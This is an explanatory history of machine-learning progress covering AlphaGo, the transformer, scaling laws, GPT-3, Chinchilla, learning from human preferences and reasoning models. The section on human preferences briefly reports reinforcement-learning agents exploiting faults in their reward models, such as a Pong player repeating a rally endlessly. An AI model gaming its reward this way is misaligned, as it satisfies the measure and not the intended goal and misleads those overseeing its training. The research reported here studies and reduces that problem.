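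After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, using four TPUs against 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, did better still:

| Version | Learned from | Chips in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Human games and self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Human games and self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
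| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Human games and self-play, with Zero's method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

For comparison, Ke Jie's rating was about 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

The table suggests that removing human knowledge accounted for only a small part of the gain. AlphaGo Master used human games and hand-chosen inputs, and was still more than 1,100 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee. Zero was only about 330 points ahead of Master. In a separate test, switching to a residual network, a design like that of the 2015 ImageNet winner, added over 600 points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

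Learning from human games did limit a program somewhat, though. The researchers trained a network with Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than Zero did, but Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) the way Zero had learned Go.

### Forecasts from before the match

The paper on the Fan Hui match says that people had believed such a win was "at least a decade away". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated this, and Plaat writes that experts in computer games had expected even grandmaster play to be at least ten years away.

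Silver and colleagues cite three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014, for their claim that the win was thought to be at least ten years away. That forecast would have been correct in 2000 or 2002, so only the 2014 work, an article in *Wired*, can be evidence that AlphaGo won earlier than expected. In it, Coulom guessed that a machine would need maybe ten years to win without a handicap, and added that he did not like making predictions.

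Other forecasts varied widely. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a 1997 prediction in *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, estimated in 2007 that it would take about ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving by about one dan a year.

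Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee match, cites two shorter forecasts. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Michael Bowling, who had led work on a nearly perfect poker program, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take at most five years.

| Forecast | Time given | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
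| *The New York Times*, 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | 2097 or later |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | About 10 years | 2017 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | 4 years | 2015 |
| Coulom, 2014 | Maybe 10 years | 2024 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | About 10 years | 2024 |
| Bowling, 2015 | At most 5 years | 2020 or earlier |

AlphaGo arrived roughly eight years earlier than Coulom and Bostrom had suggested, but close to the dates Hsu and Yamashita had given. Nobody had surveyed the experts properly, so the claim that experts expected another decade is based on a few quotations. Brundage calls such claims cherry-picked. His own examples could be cherry-picked too, since he published Bowling's estimate only after AlphaGo beat Fan.

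Yamashita's accuracy was also partly luck. He made his forecast while programs were improving quickly, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had since slowed. They still thought programs would eventually match the best players, but gave no date. Brundage thinks anyone who had repeated Yamashita's calculation in early 2015 would probably have got a later year.

But by then there was another reason to expect faster progress. DeepMind and a group at the University of Edinburgh had independently built networks that predicted expert moves. A University of Alberta timeline dates DeepMind's paper to December 2014 and Edinburgh's to February 2015. DeepMind's network won 11% of its games against Pachi, and Edinburgh's won 12% against Fuego. These scores were low, but the networks did no search, while their opponents simulated many thousands of games for each move. The obvious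 next step was to combine such a network with tree search.

Several groups took that step. One or two people at Facebook built darkforest, which gained two or three dan within a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. Someone following this work in 2015 had good reason to shorten Coulom's ten-year forecast, but probably not to expect a program to beat a professional that October.

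### AlphaGo and the earlier trend

How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend depends on how fast earlier programs had improved. At the end of 1997, Handtalk, the leading program, received an 11-stone handicap against each of three promising young Taiwanese players and won two of the games, which puts it at roughly 6 kyu. By 2015 the best programs other than AlphaGo were at 6 dan, eleven ranks higher, so they had gained about 0.6 ranks a year. Bostrom gave a higher rate for the years before 2014, about one dan a year.

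DeepMind's researchers treat 230 Elo points as roughly one dan, which makes it possible to convert AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone into years:

| AlphaGo in 2015 | Elo rating | Lead in dan | Years at 0.6 a year | Years at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many machines, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 5.3 | 9 | 5 |
| One machine, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4.2 | 7 | 4 |
| One machine, 1 GPU | about 2,200 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |

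These figures are rough. According to computer-go.info, the older results mix different rating systems and very different computers. The 0.6 is an average over fast and slow periods. The one-GPU version had only two seconds per move, while Crazy Stone had five, so its real lead was probably larger than the table shows. The four-dan lead looks sound, because AlphaGo on one machine still won 77% of its games when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones.

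AlphaGo was one to nine years ahead of the trend, depending on the hardware and the rate of progress assumed. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors without any GPU, and Brundage argues that much of AlphaGo's lead came from using far more computing power than anyone had before. He also points to the size of its team, 15 to 20 people. If a large company spends much more on a problem than anyone else has, a forecast based on small teams with modest computers will give too late a date.

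This explains the Fan Hui result well, but it explains the later results less well. By January 2017, AlphaGo Master was playing on a single machine with four TPUs and was rated more than 1,700 points higher than the version that ran on a large cluster in 2015. TPUs are powerful chips, and training the program also took a lot of computation, but no reasonable extension of the old trend would have reached that rating by then.

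*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, as saying that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and "yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its technical forerunners had come gradually, he says, but they would not have looked gradual on a graph of playing strength. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google’s Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) quotes Bostrom's calmer view that the technology was "very much continuous" with several years of earlier work.

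Both can be right, because Bostrom was talking about methods and Yudkowsky about results. Convolutional networks, self-play and tree search were familiar by 2015, but combining them on a large scale still produced several years' worth of the usual improvement in playing strength at once. Forecasters therefore cannot count on scores to improve steadily just because methods do.

The change also looked more sudden because of where human players fall on the scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating the best players. A gain of five ranks from 6 kyu to 1 kyu would have interested almost nobody outside computer Go, but the same gain from 6 dan upwards took a program past professionals and made headlines around the world.

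### Assessments after ten years

At the tenth anniversary in 2026, Lee called AlphaGo a "definitive preview of the AI era". According to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*, the remark comes from an anniversary post by Demis Hassabis. Lee had retired in 2019, citing his experience of playing against AI. Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled that nobody had expected a program to master Go any time soon, although Yamashita and Bowling had both forecast that it would happen within a fairly short time.

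The match had a large effect in East Asia, where Go has the prestige that chess has in the West. In *AI and Play, Part 2*, the historian Hansen Hsu (2020) cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called AlphaGo's wins a "Sputnik moment" for the region and said they encouraged China to invest billions in deep learning.

Professional players also got better, starting about 18 months after the Lee match, according to a study that Henrik Karlsson discusses. Volunteers released Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, around the same time. This suggests that players learned more from studying with a strong program than from seeing AlphaGo win.

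Hassabis wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemini models use "some of the techniques" that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He has an interest in linking his company's most famous result to its current products, and his remark is too general to show how much Gemini relies on that earlier work. Researchers first developed language models mainly by training them to predict text, and reinforcement learning became central only later.

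## Language models and the return of reinforcement learning, 2017–2026

ChatGPT and similar assistants are built on language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text. For several years, reinforcement learning contributed almost nothing to language models. Their usual design came from 2017 research on machine translation, and they improved mainly because companies trained larger networks on more text. Companies later used reinforcement learning to make the models follow instructions, with a method that researchers had tested on Atari games. From 2024, they also used reinforcement learning to make the models better at mathematics and programming.

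### Predicting the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For the text "The capital of France is", the error looks like this:

| Probability given to "Paris" | Error |
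|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is the average of this error over many tokens. Backpropagation and gradient descent reduce it, as they did for the digit readers. Unlike the photographs in ImageNet, the text needs no human labels, because it already contains the right answers.

A network needs varied knowledge to predict the next token well. Predicting "Paris" takes a fact about France, and predicting what follows "17 + 25 =" takes arithmetic. To write text, a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

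### What the transformer made easier

Recurrent networks such as LSTM were the standard choice for text until 2017. They process one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps however many processors are available. LSTM had dealt with vanishing gradients, but not with this limit on parallel processing.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed the transformer, which has no recurrence. It relies on a calculation called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

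attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of components in each key. Without the division by √d, a large d would produce large scores, and the softmax's gradients would become too small for training to work well.

Suppose the network is processing the last word of "The river burst its banks". To keep the example short, it uses only three earlier words, and each value is a single number that is high for words connected with water:

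| Word | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| burst | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| its | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The total is 0.90, a strong sign that these banks are not the kind that lend money. Nobody writes such scores by hand; training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

A GPU can process all the tokens in a passage at once, because it doesn't have to finish one before starting the next. In training, the network predicts every next token in a single pass, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each prediction. Attention also connects any two tokens directly, while in a recurrent network a signal between the first and last of 1,000 tokens has to pass through 999 steps. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so each attention calculation needs a million comparisons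 for 1,000 tokens and four million for 2,000.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation. BLEU, the usual score, measures how closely a program's output matches translations by people:

| System, English to German | BLEU | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, refined with reinforcement learning, several networks combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional system, several networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
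| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The smaller version trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, with about a twenty-third of the computation the convolutional system had needed. Translation quality improved less consistently. From English to French, the larger transformer was only half a point ahead of the best earlier system, and the smaller one was behind it. The strongest argument for the transformer in 2017 was that it took less computation to train, so researchers could build much larger ones.

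### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what larger networks gained. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, leaving out the weights that encode the vocabulary and positions. The loss followed a simple formula, called a power law, when enough text was available:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of weights. For 1.5 billion weights, the fraction is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have the same loss. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 0.95, which lowers it to 2.18 and raises the matching probability to about 11%.

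These are small gains for a lot of computation. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. But the gains were predictable, and similar formulas held for the amounts of text and computation. The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore use small experiments to estimate how well a very expensive network would predict text. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually, since no model can bring the loss to zero.

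### GPT-3

OpenAI built such a network the same year. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used it for different tasks without changing its weights. They described the task in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and GPT-3 continued the text. A prompt for translation might contain some English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence to translate.

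| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

The 71.2% on TriviaQA was the best result for any system that answered without looking anything up, including systems trained specifically for such questions. On CoQA, a language model with 1.5 billion weights had scored 55 a year earlier. By Kaplan's formula, going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion weights should lower the loss by only about 30%, so a modest improvement in predicting text came with a large improvement on CoQA. A smooth scaling law therefore doesn't show when a model will become useful for a particular job.

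GPT-3 also failed at some easy tasks. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Brown and colleagues could not tell whether it learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. They suspected that this varied by task. GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt, for instance, but it must have learned French in training.

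GPT-3's training involved no actions or rewards. So much progress without them cast doubt on the idea, popular after Atari and AlphaGo, that reinforcement learning was the main way to build more general systems. Yet Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up text prediction was "likely to hit limits", partly because the training treats every token as equally important. They suggested remedies including learning goals from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

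### How much text a model needs

Researchers first found that they had been dividing computation poorly between network size and training text. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × weights × tokens, so the same amount of computation can train a large network on a little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan's group had advised using most of any increase to enlarge the network. With ten times the computation, the network should be 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much text.

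Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which researchers usually lower during training. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. At that point the learning rate is still high, and the loss is worse than it would be if the schedule had ended there. Training on less text therefore looked less effective than it was.

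The DeepMind group tested its advice by building Chinchilla, with about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. They also fitted a formula in which the loss has a fixed part of 1.69, a part that shrinks with size and a part that shrinks with text:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. The formula gives these values, if one uses the exponents before rounding:

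| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Some of this lead may come from Chinchilla's better training procedure. In a more controlled test, which used the same procedure and the same amount of computation for both networks, one with 2.8 billion weights outperformed one with 4.7 billion.

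The exact formula is less reliable than the advice to increase model size and training text about equally. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points and got significantly different values. But Hoffmann's group had also estimated the best sizes by two methods that do not use the formula, and both supported the advice.

A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on 20 tokens of text per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers now deliberately train on far more than 20, because this lets them use a smaller model, which costs less to run.

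Although Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher, it did worse in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It answered 32% of the high-school mathematics questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Mathematics later became one of the main subjects in which developers used reinforcement learning.

### Learning from human preferences

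DQN learned from the game score, but nobody has a formula for scoring answers to questions. People can rate a learner's attempts, but reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people could rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by training a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements.

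They tested it on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper. The program never saw the score. Every so often, a person watched two clips of its play, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model gives each clip a total, R, and the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals R₁ and R₂ are 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 73%. If the person prefers clip 2, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Meanwhile, the game-playing network learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output instead of the score. The researchers also hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the program, because these reveal something about the goal. DQN in 2015 had used the loss of a life as a hint.

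Each game took 5,500 comparisons, about five hours of a person's time. The researchers estimated the cost at roughly $36 in wages and $25 in computing. In the racing game Enduro, the program did better than one trained on the real score, because random play rarely overtakes a car and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking one. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The method also worked where no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in under an hour, with 900 comparisons.

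A program that maximises a reward model's output will find the model's errors. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could then mark such behaviour down. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the method with demonstrations and a learner based on DQN. Their program was better than people at two of nine games without using the score, but it too exploited faults in its reward model.

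OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3. A plain language model such as GPT-3 may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compared answers instead of clips, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers people would prefer. The resulting model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed instructions more reliably. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in a similar way.

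This is the clearest connection between Atari and present systems. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 Atari experiment and GPT-3. But Atari mattered here mainly as a place to test an idea with few resources, and DQN's method contributed little. The 2017 program used A2C, which adjusts the choice of action directly, without DQN's replay memory or target network.

### Rewards for correct answers

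A program can check some answers without a human judge, by comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer or running code to see if it works. Models trained on such problems are often called reasoning models because they write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The company reported that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the country's mathematics olympiad and ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. It published few details of the training.

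The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method much more fully in January 2025. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained to predict text, and trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of human reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that the rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format.

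DeepSeek's learning procedure, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The procedure subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

| Attempt | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
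| Correct | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58 |

Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from won and lost games in much the same way.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer procedure to correct this:

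| Stage | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | A clear, conversational style |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning with fixed rules | Better reasoning in one language |
| 3 | About 800,000 examples, including the model's own best answers and other kinds of text | Writing and general skills |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning with fixed rules and a reward model | Helpful and harmless answers |

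Training uses the reward model only in the last stage. According to the survey, fixed rules are safer for building reasoning skills while those skills are still fragile. This fits the experience with Pong, since a program can exploit a reward model more easily than it can exploit a check against the right answer.

### Whether experience can replace human text

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in 2025 that the return of reinforcement learning has only begun. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises their claim that artificial intelligence is moving from learning only from human data to an "era of experience", in which systems learn from their own interactions and observations. Both men have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, so their prediction is not surprising, but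 AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is a strong precedent for it.

One reason for doubt is that R1-Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text, while AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. DQN had the same difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge. Self-play in Go avoids it because one side wins every game, even when both players move at random. Random tokens will practically never form a correct proof, so the model needs some ability from its earlier training before it can earn a reward.

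Reinforcement learning may therefore mostly make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Given 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Training could raise its success rate on a single attempt from 5% to nearly 100% without teaching it any solution it could not have found before. It is fairer to compare the two models by giving both many attempts at each problem and checking whether the trained model solves any that the original never does.

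Making a model more reliable can still lead to new abilities. If a model gets each step of a three-step problem right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts, too rarely to learn much from. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model solves the whole problem 51% of the time and can learn from that too. Repeating this process enough times could give a model abilities far beyond those it started with, so there is no sharp line between drawing out an ability and creating one.

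More reinforcement learning does seem to help. The Decoder reports that Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, attributed o3's much better performance than its predecessor, o1, to the larger scale of reinforcement learning. This is an insider's explanation, not a published experiment, and it does not show how much of the improvement came from the underlying text-trained model. Demis Hassabis expected future systems to combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type programs with the language abilities of large models.

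The supply of rewards also limits learning from experience. In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can easily check the result. It cannot check a legal argument or a history essay in the same way, so developers fall back on reward models trained on human judgements. Doctors can measure the result of a medical treatment, but it may take months to appear, and the treatment cannot be repeated millions of times like a game of Breakout.

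## What drove the acceleration

The systems that raised researchers' opinion of neural networks after 2009 mostly trained on more data and with more computation than their predecessors, while many of the ideas behind them were decades old. This table compares the main cases:

| Case | Data | Computation in training | New idea | Borrowed ideas | Who paid | What doubters said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
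| Perceptron, 1957–1962 | Small sets of simple patterns | A purpose-built machine with 512 association units | A rule that corrects weights after mistakes | McCulloch and Pitts's threshold unit | US Navy | Adding layers would be "sterile" |
| Digit reading, 1989 | 7,291 digits | Three days on a workstation | Training convolutional filters by backpropagation | Backpropagation, the neocognitron's layout | AT&T | Gradient descent would get stuck |
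| Speech, 2011 | 309 hours of calls | GPUs | A deep network inside an ordinary speech recogniser | Backpropagation, the rest of the recogniser | Microsoft, after university work | Success on read sentences might not carry over to conversation |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 1.2 million labelled photographs | Five to six days on two GPUs | Dropout | Convolution, rectified units, GPU training | University research funds | Networks could not cope with everyday photographs |
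| Atari, 2013–2015 | 38 days of play per game | About two weeks per game on one GPU | A separate target network | Q-learning, replay, convolution | DeepMind's investors, then Google | A network's value estimates could diverge |
| AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | 160,000 human games, 30 million of its own | Weeks on 50 GPUs | A value network inside a tree search | Tree search, convolution, self-play | Google | Programs needed about ten more years |
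| GPT-3, 2020 | 300 billion tokens | About 3 × 10²³ operations | Learning tasks from examples in the prompt | The transformer, next-word prediction | OpenAI and its investors | Text prediction would hit limits |

The perceptron is the only failure in the table, so the table can show that a success happened without a supposed cause, but not how often that cause was present without success. New data can't explain every success, since Microsoft's speech network needed none. Companies paid for most of the later successes, but their funding can't explain them all either, since a university group with two gaming graphics cards won the ImageNet contest.

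### Training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train 123 well-known systems. Growth sped up around 2010:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
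| Late 2015–2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Over twelve years, doubling every 21.3 months multiplies computation by about 110, while doubling every 5.7 months multiplies it by about 40 million. Uncertainty in the shorter doubling time also compounds, so the factor would be about 65,000 at 9 months and about 12 billion at 4.3 months. Even 65,000 is far above 110, so the acceleration itself is not in much doubt.

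The separate group of very large systems, which starts with AlphaGo, is less certain, because Sevilla and colleagues picked these systems out by eye and then chose a cut-off that matched. Still, the split helps explain why earlier estimates disagreed so much. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a period that ends with the first very large systems. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018–2020, partly because his starting point, AlphaGo Zero, was unusually large for 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a later estimate of 4.1 times a year, or a doubling about every six months.

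The data set is biased towards successes, since a system usually had to be widely cited, historically important or a clear advance to be included. It also counts only the final training run, not the earlier attempts.

Researchers changed which chips they used, how many they bought and how long they ran them. The chips themselves did not start improving faster in 2010. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) gives 37 million transistors per chip in 2000 and 2.3 billion in 2009, a doubling every 18 months. That is roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number doubles about every two years.

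The choice of chip made a large difference to AlexNet, which took about 160,000 times as much computation to train as LeNet-5 had in 1998. At the pre-2010 growth rate, computation would have increased by a factor of about 240 in those fourteen years. Krizhevsky used two graphics cards instead of one processor and trained for two or three times as long, which together explain at most a factor of six. The remaining factor of more than 25,000 came from each chip doing more arithmetic per day. Over the next eight years, spending mattered more. GPT-3 took roughly 670,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an increase far greater than the improvement in any single chip.

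The timing leaves some doubt about whether more compute caused the progress or followed from it. Training compute began to grow faster around 2010 but did not jump, and Sevilla and colleagues get almost the same growth rate if they start the new period in 2012. Some of the growth therefore came after neural networks had started to succeed, which gave researchers a good reason to pay for more compute.

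### Better methods

Another way to measure progress is to compare how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer image networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, needed less than a quarter of AlexNet's computation. It used 2.6 times as much computation per image but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the data. By 2019, EfficientNet needed one forty-fourth of AlexNet's computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

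The factor of 44 depends on choices about training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. Still, the gain was larger than the factor of 11 that Moore's law would give over the same seven years. It was small compared with the 300,000-fold increase that Amodei and Hernandez found in the computation used in the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018.

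Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 44 understates progress in methods, because it leaves out whatever computation AlexNet itself saved over hand-designed features. Nobody knows how much computation it would have taken to reach AlexNet's accuracy by scaling up those features. They also guess that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. The argument is sound, but it can't give a reliable figure because it compares real systems with ones nobody would build.

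Few of the improvements after AlexNet were complicated. Leech and colleagues cite a calculation by Arora and Zhang, who started from the best practice of 2011 and wrote down everything else needed to train an ImageNet network with 95% accuracy. It took 1,032 bits, about as much as 129 letters of text. The main additions were batch normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size during training, and connections that skip layers. Even short instructions can be hard to find, because there are 2¹⁰³² possible messages of that length, and researchers did not have both additions until 2015.

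### Gains that appear only at large scale

For language models, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found a much larger gain, with the computation needed for a given quality of text prediction falling by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by undoing the main changes in a small modern transformer. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes since LSTM together gave a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

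In a comparison of transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued, the factor would be about 77 at the training budgets of 2017. At the budgets of 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

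DeepMind's advice to train on more text, which led to Chinchilla, would contribute another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining changes a factor of 2.6. Together with the transformer's contribution, these multiply to about 3,360. The transformer and the advice about text account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

These estimates extrapolate a long way. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The researchers also had far less guidance on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better LSTM settings could shrink the gap. But the gap widened within the range they tested, and when they varied the difference in slope by a quarter in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

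If this is right, the measured rate of progress in methods depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. As compute budgets grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

The result also matters for estimates based on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If that is wrong, a researcher with a small budget may gain much less from new methods than estimated.

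### Data and shared tests

Training sets grew from a few thousand digits in 1989 to 1.2 million photographs in 2012 and hundreds of billions of tokens by 2020. The internet made this cheap by supplying the pictures and text and by letting Li's team hire people around the world to label the pictures. In games, computation could replace collected data, as when AlphaGo's policy network played millions of games against itself.

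The amount of data probably mattered more than its quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed by no more than a factor of three in how efficiently a model learned from them. Its researchers claimed a factor of ten for their own new collection, so careful selection may have become more important.

Many data sets were also benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, with a lull in the 1970s and wide use from the late 1980s. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) think the shift to judging progress by benchmarks prepared the way for deep learning. After funding for AI fell in the 1980s, the US government steered researchers towards tasks with a measurable score. Scores let funders see progress easily and let newcomers tell which methods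 were ahead without knowing the field well.

Shared benchmarks help explain why opinion changed so quickly once neural networks started to win, but not why the acceleration came when it did. Speech researchers had shared tests from at least the early 1990s, and other methods got the best scores for most of the time until 2009. Once networks did start to win, benchmarks made their success harder to dismiss. Reviewers could reject a neural network paper for giving no insight into how vision works, as they had done to LeCun, but entries in the ImageNet contest were ranked only by their error rates.

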